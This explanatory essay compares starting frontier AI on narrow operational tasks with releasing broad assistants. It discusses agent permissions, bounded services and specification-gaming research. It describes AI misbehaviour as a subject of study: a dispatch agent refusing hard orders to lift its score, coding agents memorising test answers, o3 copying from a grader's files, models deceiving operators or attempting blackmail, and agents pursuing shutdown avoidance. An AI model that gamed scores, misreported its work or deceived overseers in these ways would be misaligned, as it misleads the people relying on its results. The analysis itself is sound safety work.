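# Should Highly Capable AI Systems First Be Deployed on Narrow Operational Tasks or as Broad Assistants?

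## Models, agents and the ways they are released

A company that has built a new AI system must decide who will use it first, and for what. It could give the system one narrow job, such as planning delivery routes or fixing a company's code, or offer it to the public as an assistant that takes almost any request, from a tax form to a bedtime story. It is less obvious than it seems which is the more careful way to begin.

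The choice between narrow and broad deployment arises only because the leading AI systems are general. An older route-planning program can only plan routes, so nobody has to decide whether to release it first as a broad assistant. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, uses the term "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform many kinds of task. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. According to the report, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which helps explain why developers don't build a new one for each job.

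### One model, many products

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input into an output. People use it only as part of a system, which is the model plus the software around it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. Filters that block harmful requests or answers are also part of the system. The company that builds the system may not be the one that built the model. For example, a retailer's customer-service chatbot may run on a model rented from another company.

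The same model can be used in very different products. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a frontier model released in 2026, describes the model filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising calendars. The model also runs inside Devin, a coding agent that another company sells. A single model could also run both a warehouse's scheduling program and a public chatbot, with identical weights. So the choice between narrow and broad is mostly about deployment. The developer already has the model and still has to decide what to build around it and who can use it.

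An *operational task* is a recurring job inside an organisation with a stated output. In logistics, a system might assign parcels to vans and redo the plan when a road closes. In scheduling, it might draw up next week's shifts for a warehouse. In code maintenance, it might take a bug report, find the fault, change the code and run the tests. The first two examples are illustrations, but code maintenance is an established market with products such as Devin. A *narrow deployment* confines a system to a fixed set of such tasks, with only the tools and permissions they need, though a deployment can be narrow in some respects and broad in others. A *broad assistant* is a system that its developer offers to many users for an open-ended range of requests.

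### From model to agent

All three jobs need more than a chat window. An *agent* is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and reacts to the results. A *tool* is any software the model can call, such as a database query, a command line, an email account or sometimes another agent. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), exchanges with a chatbot are often short and self-contained, whereas an agent can spend minutes or hours on a delegated task.

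*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the model produces either a text reply or a request to use a tool at each step. If it requests a tool, ordinary software runs the tool and adds the output to the text the model processes at the next step.

Suppose a warehouse manager asks a model to draw up next week's roster for the packing floor, with nobody working over 40 hours and two forklift drivers on every shift. The model's first output is a request for the table of staff availability, which the software around the model fetches. The second is a request for the order forecast, since busy days need more staff. The third writes a draft into the rostering program, which returns an error because Thursday night has only one driver. The model then produces a corrected draft, the program accepts it, and the model's last output is a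 message telling the manager that the roster is ready. Developers call the software that runs this cycle a scaffold, or a harness. It has little or no intelligence of its own, but without it the model could only write text and couldn't fetch the data or enter the roster into the program.

An agent's *permissions* determine what it is technically able to read, change, delete, spend or send. The rostering agent might be able to read availability but not wages, and to save a draft but not publish it. Permissions differ from instructions. If the manager writes "do not publish the roster" but the agent's account has the right to publish, the model can still send staff a half-finished roster by mistake. If the account lacks that right, any attempt to publish fails whatever the model produces.

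Hong and colleagues point to an example of this in a benchmark (a standard test) that simulates an airline's support desk. The airline's policy forbids changes to a trip once the passenger has flown any part of it. The agent could still cancel a flight that had already flown, because the rule appeared only in its instructions and no software enforced it.

### Training by reward, and instruction at the time of use

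Instructions also differ from training, and the difference bears on how a developer can make a deployment narrow in the first place.

Developers build a model in two broad stages. In pre-training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months of computation. Post-training then refines the model for use, partly through *training by reward*, which researchers call reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the algorithm shifts the weights so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more probable. Bengio and colleagues distinguish scores based on human feedback about which outputs people prefer from scores based on automatic checks, which can be used for work such as mathematics and programming, for example by testing whether code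 passes its tests.

An instruction given when a model is used does not change the model's weights. The manager's 40-hour limit is part of the text for one job and has no effect on the next. A reward given during training does change the weights, so it can alter the behaviour of every product that runs on them. If a developer trained its model on thousands of simulated rosters and scored each by how few gaps it left, the training might also affect how the model handles jobs that don't involve rosters. Nobody can infer those effects simply from the training task.

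A developer can narrow a deployment in two ways. It can leave the model unchanged and restrict its instructions, tools and permissions, or it can train the model further for the task, which produces a variant with different weights. It can also do both, but the two methods carry different risks. The developer can quickly tighten or lift a restriction on tools, while a change to the weights is present wherever those weights are used.

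### Who has access, and what the system is for

Developers usually give access to a model in stages. In *internal deployment*, the developer's own staff and systems use the model, before or without outside release. *Limited release* gives access only to selected outside partners. *Public release* opens the system to anyone who signs up, often for a fee. The stages can follow one another quickly. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and announced that paying ChatGPT subscribers would have it within days, as would customers of its API, the interface through which other companies' software can send requests to a model.

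The stages describe who is allowed to use a system, which can differ from who actually uses it. For the first few months after OpenAI released Codex, its coding agent, to the public, ChatGPT was still the default AI tool for work inside OpenAI.

Releasing a model through an API blurs the distinction between narrow and broad deployment. Each customer may build a narrow product, such as a returns desk or a parts catalogue, but the developer has released the model for almost any use its terms allow, and customers decide what to use it for. Publishing the weights goes further, since anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter the model. The developer no longer controls access, so it cannot insist on a narrow start.

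Access to a system can be open or restricted, and its use can be broad or narrow. These vary independently, and real deployments come close to covering all four combinations. Restricted, narrow deployment is the hardest to find an example of. The best candidate is OpenAI's internal use of agents to check on training runs, the long computations that produce new models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports how well the agents do this.

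| | Narrow: a fixed set of tasks | Broad: open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|
| **Restricted access:** the developer's staff or selected partners | Agents checking training runs inside OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra in its first days, with a limited set of organisations |
| **Public access:** anyone who signs up or buys | An airline's support agent, open to any passenger, with tools for reservations only | GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT, for any paying subscriber |

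The training-run example is a loose fit because, although the job is narrow, OpenAI's staff also give agents many other kinds of research task. The other three fit better. The airline's agent may talk to a very large number of strangers, but it can do very little for them beyond looking up or refunding a ticket. Astra's few early users could ask it for nearly anything.

How many people can use a system and how many tasks it can do are separate choices. A developer that is nervous about a new system can limit either one without limiting the other, and a good reason to limit users is not necessarily a reason to limit tasks. A small group of partners using a broad assistant may find faults that would never appear if the system only drew up staff rosters. A narrow customer service agent that is open to the public will meet people trying to trick it into giving them a refund.

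### What agents can do in late 2026

The importance of choosing between narrow and broad deployment depends on how much an agent can do unattended. The best-known measure of this is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in hours of human work, at which an agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the agent on each task six times and fits a curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

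The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% horizon reflects an average success rate, which can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

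METR's older set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours, and by 2026 the best models had reached that range. In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that would take a human expert about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. If that rate lasts, the length will increase tenfold in a year. The human times behind the new figures are mostly estimates, so "a week" is approximate.

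AI has improved much faster at some kinds of work than at others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links this to training by reward, which has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check answers, but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to appear. When METR asked models to design new tests for its own research, its staff judged none of the results useful.

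Agents also perform much worse inside companies than the headline figure might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures agents on the company's own research work. According to Udinmwen's account, agents working without help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They managed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks about running models for users. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field. None met the organisation's standard for employees.

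In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap between benchmark and workplace performance. At 80% reliability, METR-style estimates of the time horizon are 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI observes in its own work, and 41 times longer than Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam extrapolates the benchmark horizons from a general index of capability. The direction is hard to dispute, though, because METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, since they are self-contained, well specified and automatically scored. In Faisal's summary of Naam's figures, OpenAI's internal horizon at that reliability is about 16 minutes. An agent in late 2026 may finish a well-specified software project that would take an expert a week, while agents of the same generation fail about one time in five on 15-minute jobs in ordinary, messier office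 work.

A fair comparison of possible first uses has to hold this uneven capability fixed. Otherwise a weak system on a narrow job will look safer than a strong one on a broad job for reasons unrelated to breadth. The comparison is also about the order of uses, since a system that begins in a warehouse may reach the public a few months later. Avoiding harm cannot be the only aim, because a system that nobody uses injures no one but also helps no one, and its developer learns very little from it. The question is therefore which first use, for a system of given capability, gives the best balance of harm avoided, knowledge gained and benefit delivered.

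## What makes a deployment narrow, and the argument for starting there

A developer that plans to start narrow could mean using a model with few abilities, using a model trained on one kind of work, assigning the model a single task, giving it few tools and permissions, or limiting how many people feel the effects. Evidence that one kind of narrowness is safe may not apply to another.

### Five kinds of narrowness

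The glossary of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international meeting of AI researchers, defines narrow intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals in a narrow domain. No frontier model is narrow by that definition, because it keeps its other abilities whatever job it is given. GPT-6 Astra, if deployed to plan parcel routes, could still write a convincing scam email. Developers can try to train a dangerous ability out of a model, a method called machine unlearning, but a modest amount of further training often brings it back.

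Narrow training does not always produce narrow ability. A program trained only on the board game Go can only play Go, but a language model trained further on rosters keeps most of what it learned before. A narrow job may also need broad training. A translation program does one thing, but to translate a repair manual or a history book well, it has to have learned a good deal about engines or wars.

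A task is narrow if it has a stated output and an end, like "Draw up next week's roster." "Keep the warehouse well staffed" isn't narrow, though it sounds just as modest, because the job is never finished, and raising wages, poaching a rival's drivers and lobbying for a new bus route would all help.

A developer can be surest of narrow tools and permissions, because ordinary software enforces them.

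AI systems often affect people who don't use them. In one scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a collection of imagined futures in which AI ends humanity, society lets narrow systems act on the public freely but bars general systems from doing anything that affects a person who hasn't agreed to it in advance. The scenario's example of a narrow system is a social media algorithm, which may determine what billions of people read. Even in that imagined society, deciding whether a system is narrow or general is always a judgement call.

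### Four hard cases

An AI system can have broad permissions even when its task is narrow. For example, a coding agent whose only job is to fix bugs might have a shell and internet access. The shell, a command line that can run any program on the computer, lets the agent do nearly everything a programmer at the machine could do, and the internet connection lets it reach other people's machines. The developer could confine the agent to an isolated copy of the code with no network access, but some repairs need software that the agent would have to download.

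An agent running a small shop has a broad job, even though the scale is small. It has to set prices, order stock, answer complaints and deal with suppliers, and the goal of making a profit has no natural end. Developers have tried this with real shops, where little money is at stake and a bad week does limited damage.

A company might also use a general model only to find flaws in software, which is close to how Anthropic first released its Claude Mythos model. The task is narrow, and the model's permissions can be narrow too if it works on an offline copy of the software. But a flaw in a widely used program affects everyone who runs it, and a description of the flaw is as useful to attackers as to the people trying to fix it.

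The last case is a conventional program that can only draw up rosters, used by a company with 50,000 workers. If a bug leaves 2% of them without shifts for a week, 1,000 people lose a week's pay.

| | Abilities | Training | Task | Tools and permissions | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coding agent with a shell and internet access** | Broad | Broad | Narrow | Broad | Few normally, many if it goes wrong |
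| **Agent running a small shop** | Broad | Broad | Open-ended | Moderate: money, messages, orders | Few |
| **General model that only finds software flaws** | Broad | Broad | Narrow | Narrow, if it works offline | Everyone who runs the software |
| **Roster program for 50,000 workers** | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | 50,000 |

Starting narrow with a finished frontier model has to mean limiting its task, its permissions and, as far as the developer can choose, the number of people it affects. Arguments that rely on a model having few abilities don't apply to such a model.

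### Bounded services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) worked out in detail how a very capable system might do bounded work. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for writing about nanotechnology, objected to picturing advanced AI as a single mind with its own goals and proposed thinking of it as a growing set of services. The AI researcher Rohin Shah gives the definition in a summary of the report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*: a service produces bounded results for some task, with bounded resources and in bounded time.

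For a rostering service, the bounded result is one roster for one week. Its resources might be the staff table and a fixed amount of computing power, and the program might stop after ten minutes. An agent told to cut staffing costs as far as possible, with no end date, could always use more money and computing power, and it can't cut costs if someone switches it off. Acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown help with almost any open-ended goal, so safety researchers worry that a capable agent would do both. They call such steps convergent instrumental subgoals. The rostering service gains nothing from a plan that would only help next year. However, Shah's summary acknowledges that a subgoal can still be useful if it helps before the time is up. For example, taking computing power from another program in the second minute might improve the roster by the ninth.

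Drexler is also optimistic because training a system hard to do one task well tends to remove whatever doesn't help with that task, much as designing a car for racing leaves no room for forty passengers. Long-term scheming rarely improves a translation, so training for translation should remove it.

A system with broad knowledge can still be deployed on a narrow task. A superhuman translator would count as a service even though it would need detailed knowledge of science, engineering and history. Drexler separates the breadth of a system's knowledge from the breadth of its task, so his idea is still useful for frontier models, which know a great deal about nearly everything.

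The market has favoured general models that companies rent and adapt, whereas Drexler expected developers to meet varied needs with specialised systems and to see little value in one general agent. Shah doubted this prediction at the time, because single systems trained end to end on a whole problem had repeatedly beaten systems that people assembled from parts. The limits on a service now come mostly from the deployment around the model, and Drexler's point about what training removes gives little reassurance about a broadly trained model.

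Two further doubts apply to agents. Shah points out that the worrying cases involve systems that learn or plan while in use, or that have access to an external memory. If a rostering agent keeps files from one week to the next, the ten-minute limit no longer bounds what it can work towards. In the discussion below the summary, the computer engineer Wei Dai imagines someone asking a bounded planning service for a plan to cure cancer. The service stops on time, but its plan could still include deceiving anyone who might object. Shah answers that dangerous subgoals should be easier to catch in a plan people can read, though he admits he can't say exactly why. This safeguard also depends on a person reading the plan, so the planner's time limit offers no protection if another program carries the plan out automatically.

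### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building superintelligence, sorts AI systems more simply, by autonomy (how independently a system acts), generality (how many kinds of thing it can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). It argues that the serious danger comes from systems that are high in all three, and it calls systems that lack at least one "Tool AI". An auction bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable. A small language model is general but not autonomous or very capable. The program AlphaGo was superb at Go but not general.

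Researchers from companies, universities and governments used the same scheme when they met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for safety research. They added the example of a future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver. The car would be highly autonomous and highly capable, but they expect almost no risk of people losing control of it, because it can only drive. They also matched a line of research to each property: limiting what an agent can affect, removing abilities in dangerous subjects, and using no more intelligence than a job needs.

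The last of these is easy to overlook in a debate about breadth. A company that needs rosters could use an older, weaker model instead of confining a frontier one. That doesn't help a developer decide what to do with its newest system, but it means a customer's safest narrow deployment may not involve that system.

The scheme has limits when applied to a first deployment. A frontier model drawing up rosters is still general and intelligent. Only its reduced autonomy and smaller task keep it out of the dangerous region, and a change of settings can reverse both. *Keep the Future Human* also warns that pushing one property very hard tends to raise the others. The scheme is mainly about losing control of AI, so it leaves out the number of people affected. The program covering 50,000 workers would count as an ordinary tool because it is low on generality and intelligence.

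### Medicine, proteins and driving

Some people in the industry now defend a version of the narrow approach. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, sets out its plans in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He wants superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance, but aimed at particular problems and with real limits on its autonomy. He argues that people would have to keep an open-ended, self-improving system under control forever, and he has found nobody with a reassuring account of how to do that. He thinks superintelligences that each work in one domain would be easier to align with human interests and to contain.

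His main example is MAI-DxO, a medical diagnosis program. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes how the program turns a language model into a virtual panel of doctors. At each step the panel can ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis. It checks the cost and its own reasoning before going ahead. Suleyman reported in 2025 that it solved 85% of the very hard cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes as puzzles, against about 20% for human doctors.

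A fuller study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives the results for 304 of the journal's cases. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% correctly, while general physicians diagnosed 22% correctly unaided and 36% with textbooks and internet search. On cases from American emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%. According to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), the program's diagnoses cost a third to a half as much as the doctors'.

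These differences are large, but the comparison somewhat favors the program, because hospitals usually send such difficult cases to specialists or a team, and the study included no specialists. The study was also a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that it did not establish whether patients would fare better. Microsoft has arranged research with real patients at a Boston hospital, which should help answer that question.

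The study is good evidence that a system confined to one field can be very useful, but much weaker evidence for Suleyman's claim about control, which it did not test. MAI-DxO also isn't a specialised intelligence in the sense he suggests in his essay. IT之家 reports that much of the improvement came from better underlying models, and that the best results came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which are general. MAI-DxO is narrow because it can do only a few things in a consultation. In the same essay, Suleyman also promises a very broad product, an AI companion for everyone who wants one, to help people learn, get things done and feel supported.

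Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of large language models, argues that the industry can't guarantee that generative AI will follow its safety instructions. In a *New York Times* passage quoted by Goforth (2025), in *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*, he makes this argument and cites studies in which models deceived their operators or tried to use blackmail. He says more specialised systems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Waymo's driving system, won't misbehave this way because they operate within much narrower limits. At an event that December, he said of language models that "you can't really align them", according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025).

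Marcus is surely right that AlphaFold, which outputs protein structures, couldn't blackmail anyone. Waymo's cars couldn't either, but they can still hit a pedestrian, so his point covers one kind of misbehaviour and not accidents in general. The bigger problem is that engineers built both systems for their jobs from the start. Their record is little evidence about a frontier model that a company has assigned to deliveries, because that model is still able to write a blackmail note. Marcus's argument is therefore a reason to build specialised systems, but it doesn't help a developer decide where to first use a general system it already has.

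### The argument in six premises

That argument draws on several of these writers, though none of them states it in quite this form. It has six premises:

1. A developer can specify a narrow task more completely than an open-ended one, so there is less room for the system to do something that meets the instructions but that nobody wanted.
2. If the developer trains the model further for the task, the training changes how it does that task and little else.
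3. People and software can check narrow work more easily.
4. When the system fails, the damage stays within the job.
5. The developer learns enough from narrow use to make broader use safer later.
6. Commercial and legal incentives don't lead the developer or its customers to remove the limits too soon.

If all six premises hold, a developer with a new and very capable system has a good reason to start with narrow tasks. The premises are matters of degree, and they don't all apply to every deployment. For example, the premise about training is irrelevant if the developer restricts only the system's tools and doesn't change its weights.

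The premise about learning matters more than it may seem to. Suppose the developer intends to offer a broad assistant eventually. Call the expected harm of the narrow period N. Call the expected harm of a broad release B if it happens at once, and B′ if it happens after the narrow period. Starting narrow reduces the total only if

N + B′ < B.

Easy specification, easy checking and contained failures help make N small, but they don't make B′ smaller than B. If a year of drawing up rosters taught the developer nothing about how the system behaves with the public, B′ would equal B, and the narrow start would have added N and delayed everything else. The delay itself might be useful, since other companies and governments could use the time to prepare. But unless the developer never releases a broad assistant, most of the reduction in harm has to come from what it learns and acts on.

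Starting with a narrow task also means forgoing some benefits. Suleyman expects his approach to deliver almost all the benefits of AI, which may be partly true if the narrow task is diagnosis. But if the task is planning van routes, people who could have used the system to understand a medical test or a legal letter have to wait. The argument doesn't determine how long a wait is acceptable or which narrow task should come first.

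### From separate services to a general system

Even if the premises hold for every agent a company uses, the company could still end up with a general system. A warehouse might have one agent for rosters, one for routes and one for purchasing, each with a fixed output and few permissions. Its managers then add another agent that uses the others as tools to keep costs down. The original agents haven't changed, but together they can now cut the number of drivers, reroute the vans to cover the gap and switch to a cheaper supplier, and nobody has specified or tested that combination.

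Drexler accepts that services can together amount to general intelligence. One service could create new services, so the collection could take on any task. He thinks such a collection would still be safer than a single agent, because bounded systems need not pursue one goal and would exchange information through defined channels that people could inspect.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the idea with Drexler several times, argues in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that competition would erode this advantage. He thinks powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, and weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent. Many jobs don't divide neatly. Ngo's example is writing the essay itself, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind while constantly revising it. He can't see how separate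 services would divide that work. A service that coordinated the others would need broad knowledge and long-running plans, which would make it much like the agent Drexler hoped to avoid.

Ngo also expects companies to remove people from the process. A company would have little reason to keep a chief executive who couldn't improve on the strategy one AI proposes or the way another carries it out, and it might give the combined system a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler, by Ngo's account, agrees that this would be dangerous and regards it as a more relevant threat than the others. They differ over how likely it is, and Drexler argues in his report that competition gives companies little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI.

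Frontier models have made it easier to combine services than either Drexler or Ngo assumed. Ngo thought separately built parts would be hard to join well, but when one general model runs all the warehouse's agents, a manager can give the rostering agent the purchasing tools without joining separate systems. The limits therefore have to cover the connections between agents as well as each agent. Even so, Ngo thinks that systems built from bounded services are significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than unified agents with unbounded goals, and that Drexler's model may describe the early steps towards general AI well. He is more worried about what comes afterwards, so his objection is more about whether a developer can keep its systems narrow than about whether it should start with narrow ones.

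### Danger in a single field

The specialized ability that makes a system narrow can also make it dangerous. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an expert with bad intentions could develop a new bioweapon with a model that was good at biology and little else. Large-scale cyberattacks wouldn't need general intelligence either, nor would helping an amateur build a dirty bomb (a device that spreads radioactive material). The article predicts that if AI keeps improving unevenly, the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in the rest. Drexler's report similarly warns that AI services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to develop.

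This doesn't refute Suleyman or the scheme of autonomy, generality and intelligence, because both mainly address the risk of people losing control of AI, and Transformer grants that this risk does depend on general intelligence. The danger here is misuse, which restricting a model to one task doesn't prevent if the task itself is harmful. A model that only designs viruses is safer when fewer people can use it, and adding an unrelated function, such as suggesting cooking recipes, wouldn't change the danger. For misuse, limiting who has access may therefore matter more than limiting the range of tasks.

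The premise about containment holds only when the output can't do much harm outside the job. Most operational work meets this condition fairly well. Someone who broke into a rostering agent might learn when the security guards change shift, which is bad but limited. Code maintenance meets it less well, because an agent that finds a security flaw in order to repair it also produces information an attacker could use.

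## Specification gaming on operational tasks

The argument for starting with narrow tasks assumes that a developer can specify them more completely than open-ended ones. "Deliver these parcels by noon" does leave less open to interpretation than "help our customers". But a company that uses an agent for deliveries also needs to measure the agent's performance, usually with a number, and the agent can raise that number while the deliveries get worse.

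### Gaming, error and disobedience

*Specification gaming* means scoring well on a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want, without achieving what they want. Much of the machine-learning literature calls this reward hacking, but *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses that name only for cases where an agent exploits the measuring process itself, for example by editing the program that grades it.

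Suppose a dispatch agent turns down a delivery to a farm 15 miles away. If it misread the address as 50 miles away, it made an error. If its manager had told it to accept everything within 20 miles, it disobeyed. But if it broke no rule and turned the farm down because a late parcel would have lowered its score, it was gaming. Better maps would prevent the error, and software that accepts nearby orders automatically would prevent the disobedience. The gaming will continue until the company changes the score or removes the agent's ability to manipulate it.

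All three look the same to the farmer, so an auditor has to read the record of what the agent did. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of coding and office agents for Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. The auditors count a run as gaming only if the record contains evidence of a concrete way around the task, a deliberate choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. One agent wrote seven working tests and passed, although it put them in a new file and the task required an existing one. The auditors blamed a weak grader, because nothing suggested that the agent was exploiting it. They did count it as gaming when another agent, which knew the first six characters of the correct answer, invented a constant that made its own answer begin with them.

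### A dispatch agent and its score

A clear numerical target lets a manager notice when an agent gets worse and lets a developer train the agent by reward. A broad assistant has no such target, so its developer often relies on whether users approve of its answers, which is also a flawed proxy.

The number used to score an operational task is easy to check because it is much simpler than the service it measures. That simplicity also lets an agent game it, because the agent can sacrifice anything the number doesn't measure without lowering its score.

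A company might score an agent that accepts orders, assigns them to vans and plans the routes on the share of accepted orders that arrive on time. If the agent accepts all 1,000 orders in a week and plans well, it might deliver 920 on time, or 92%. But if it can predict which 100 orders are the hardest, 60 of which would be late, it can decline all 100, deliver 880 of the other 900 on time and raise its score to 97.8%. As a result, 40 fewer customers get their parcels on time, and the 60 whose parcels would have been late get none.

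| What the company could measure | Agent accepts all 1,000 orders | Agent declines the 100 hardest |
|---|---|---|
| **On-time share of accepted orders** | 92.0% | 97.8% |
| **On-time share of all orders placed** | 92.0% | 88.0% |
| **Customers served on time** | 920 | 880 |
| **Customers turned away** | 0 | 100 |

The trick doesn't depend on these particular figures. If *a* of *n* accepted orders arrive on time, then declining *m* of them, of which *x* would have been on time, raises the share whenever

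x/m < a/n.

The hardest 100 orders have an on-time rate of 40%, far below the 92% rate for all 1,000. At first, declining any order with less than a 92% chance of arriving on time raises the agent's expected score. Once the agent has declined the hardest 100, the threshold is 97.8%, so it can raise its score further by declining some orders that were previously worth accepting. An agent that keeps maximizing the score ends up accepting only orders that are almost certain to arrive on time.

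The company can easily fix this by counting every order placed, which drops the gaming agent's score to 88%, or by removing the agent's permission to decline orders. But someone has to anticipate each of the other ways the agent could raise its new score. If it also sets the promised delivery times, it can promise Friday instead of Wednesday. If it keeps the delivery records, it can mark parcels as delivered when the van turns into the street.

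Specification gaming is easier to prevent when the agent controls little. If it can only choose which van carries which parcel, and customers' signatures record the deliveries, the best way left to raise its score is to plan better routes. Narrow permissions therefore protect a developer more than a narrow job description does, since the agent that declined 100 orders had a narrow task.

### Passing the tests without finishing the program

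Researchers have measured specification gaming most carefully in programming, where companies already use a numerical proxy. A programmer writes automated tests, and the agent works until its code passes them. When an agent writes tens of thousands of lines, few people read them all, so companies rely mostly on the tests to check the code.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, built 30 tasks to find out how much a passed test is worth. The smallest is a program that reads a common data format, which takes about 1,500 lines of code, and the largest is the core of an operating system, at about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. The researchers keep back a second set that combines the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that it can join two tables, group the results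 and filter them, while a hidden test asks for all three in one query. The hidden tests add no new requirements, and for every task the researchers have a reference program that passes both sets. They define the gap as

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

A program that does what the specification asks should have no gap between its scores on the visible and hidden tests. Every frontier agent came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but many of their programs did much worse on the hidden ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had average gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. Giving agents more attempts did not reliably shrink the gap. One agent was supposed to write a compiler, a program that translates code for a machine to run, but instead produced a 2,900-line table of the test inputs with their correct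 answers.

The gap grew with program size. Zhao and colleagues found that its 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines. On tasks over 25,000 lines it reached 100 points, which means a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. The fit is weak, though, with an R² of 0.21, where 1 would mean that size explained all the variation. Some small programs have features that interact awkwardly, and some large ones divide neatly into parts.

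Zhao and colleagues go too far in treating any positive gap as gaming. The table of memorised answers is clearly gaming. But an agent that builds each feature properly and then fails to make the features work together would leave the same kind of gap, and it may just not be good enough at programming. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if much of the gap were ordinary failure. Either way, a company that has to use the program is left with a report of passed tests and software that doesn't work.

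All the tasks in SpecBench are narrow in the sense of having a stated output. They varied in length and complexity, and results were much better on the short ones. This partly supports the case for bounded work, since a developer that assigns small repairs can trust a test report more than a developer that assigns a whole system can.

### Shortcuts and how often agents take them

Thaman's benchmark uses the record of an agent's actions to detect gaming, so it can distinguish gaming from failure better than a gap in test scores can. One task is to retrieve certain record numbers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps when done honestly. In one run, OpenAI's o3 listed the files in its folder, found an index that belonged to the grader, and copied the answers from it in two steps. The agent's instructions didn't mention grading, so leaving that out doesn't prevent gaming if the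 agent can find the grader's files.

Among 13 older models, the rate of such exploits ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. R1-Zero has the same architecture and pre-training as DeepSeek-V3, which had a rate of 0.6%, but its later training relied almost entirely on reward, while V3 was mainly trained to imitate good examples. The two models' training also differed in other ways, as Thaman warns, but the gap is large and appeared in all four task families.

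Models also gamed more when tasks were harder. When Thaman lengthened the honest route and left the shortcuts unchanged, the rate rose for every model that had been above zero, and the two Claude models at 0% rose to 1.8% and 1.2%. Those two increases are too small to mean much individually. In chains of linked steps, the rates jumped at the fifth step, the first one where the agent could not check its own result. A company that tests an agent on easy rosters may therefore underestimate how often it will game harder ones, such as those for the week before Christmas.

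The most useful result for a developer is that changing the agent's environment prevented most exploits. Thaman protected the grading files, limited what the agent could read and checked its output more strictly. Across all models, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. A narrow deployment makes restrictions like these possible.

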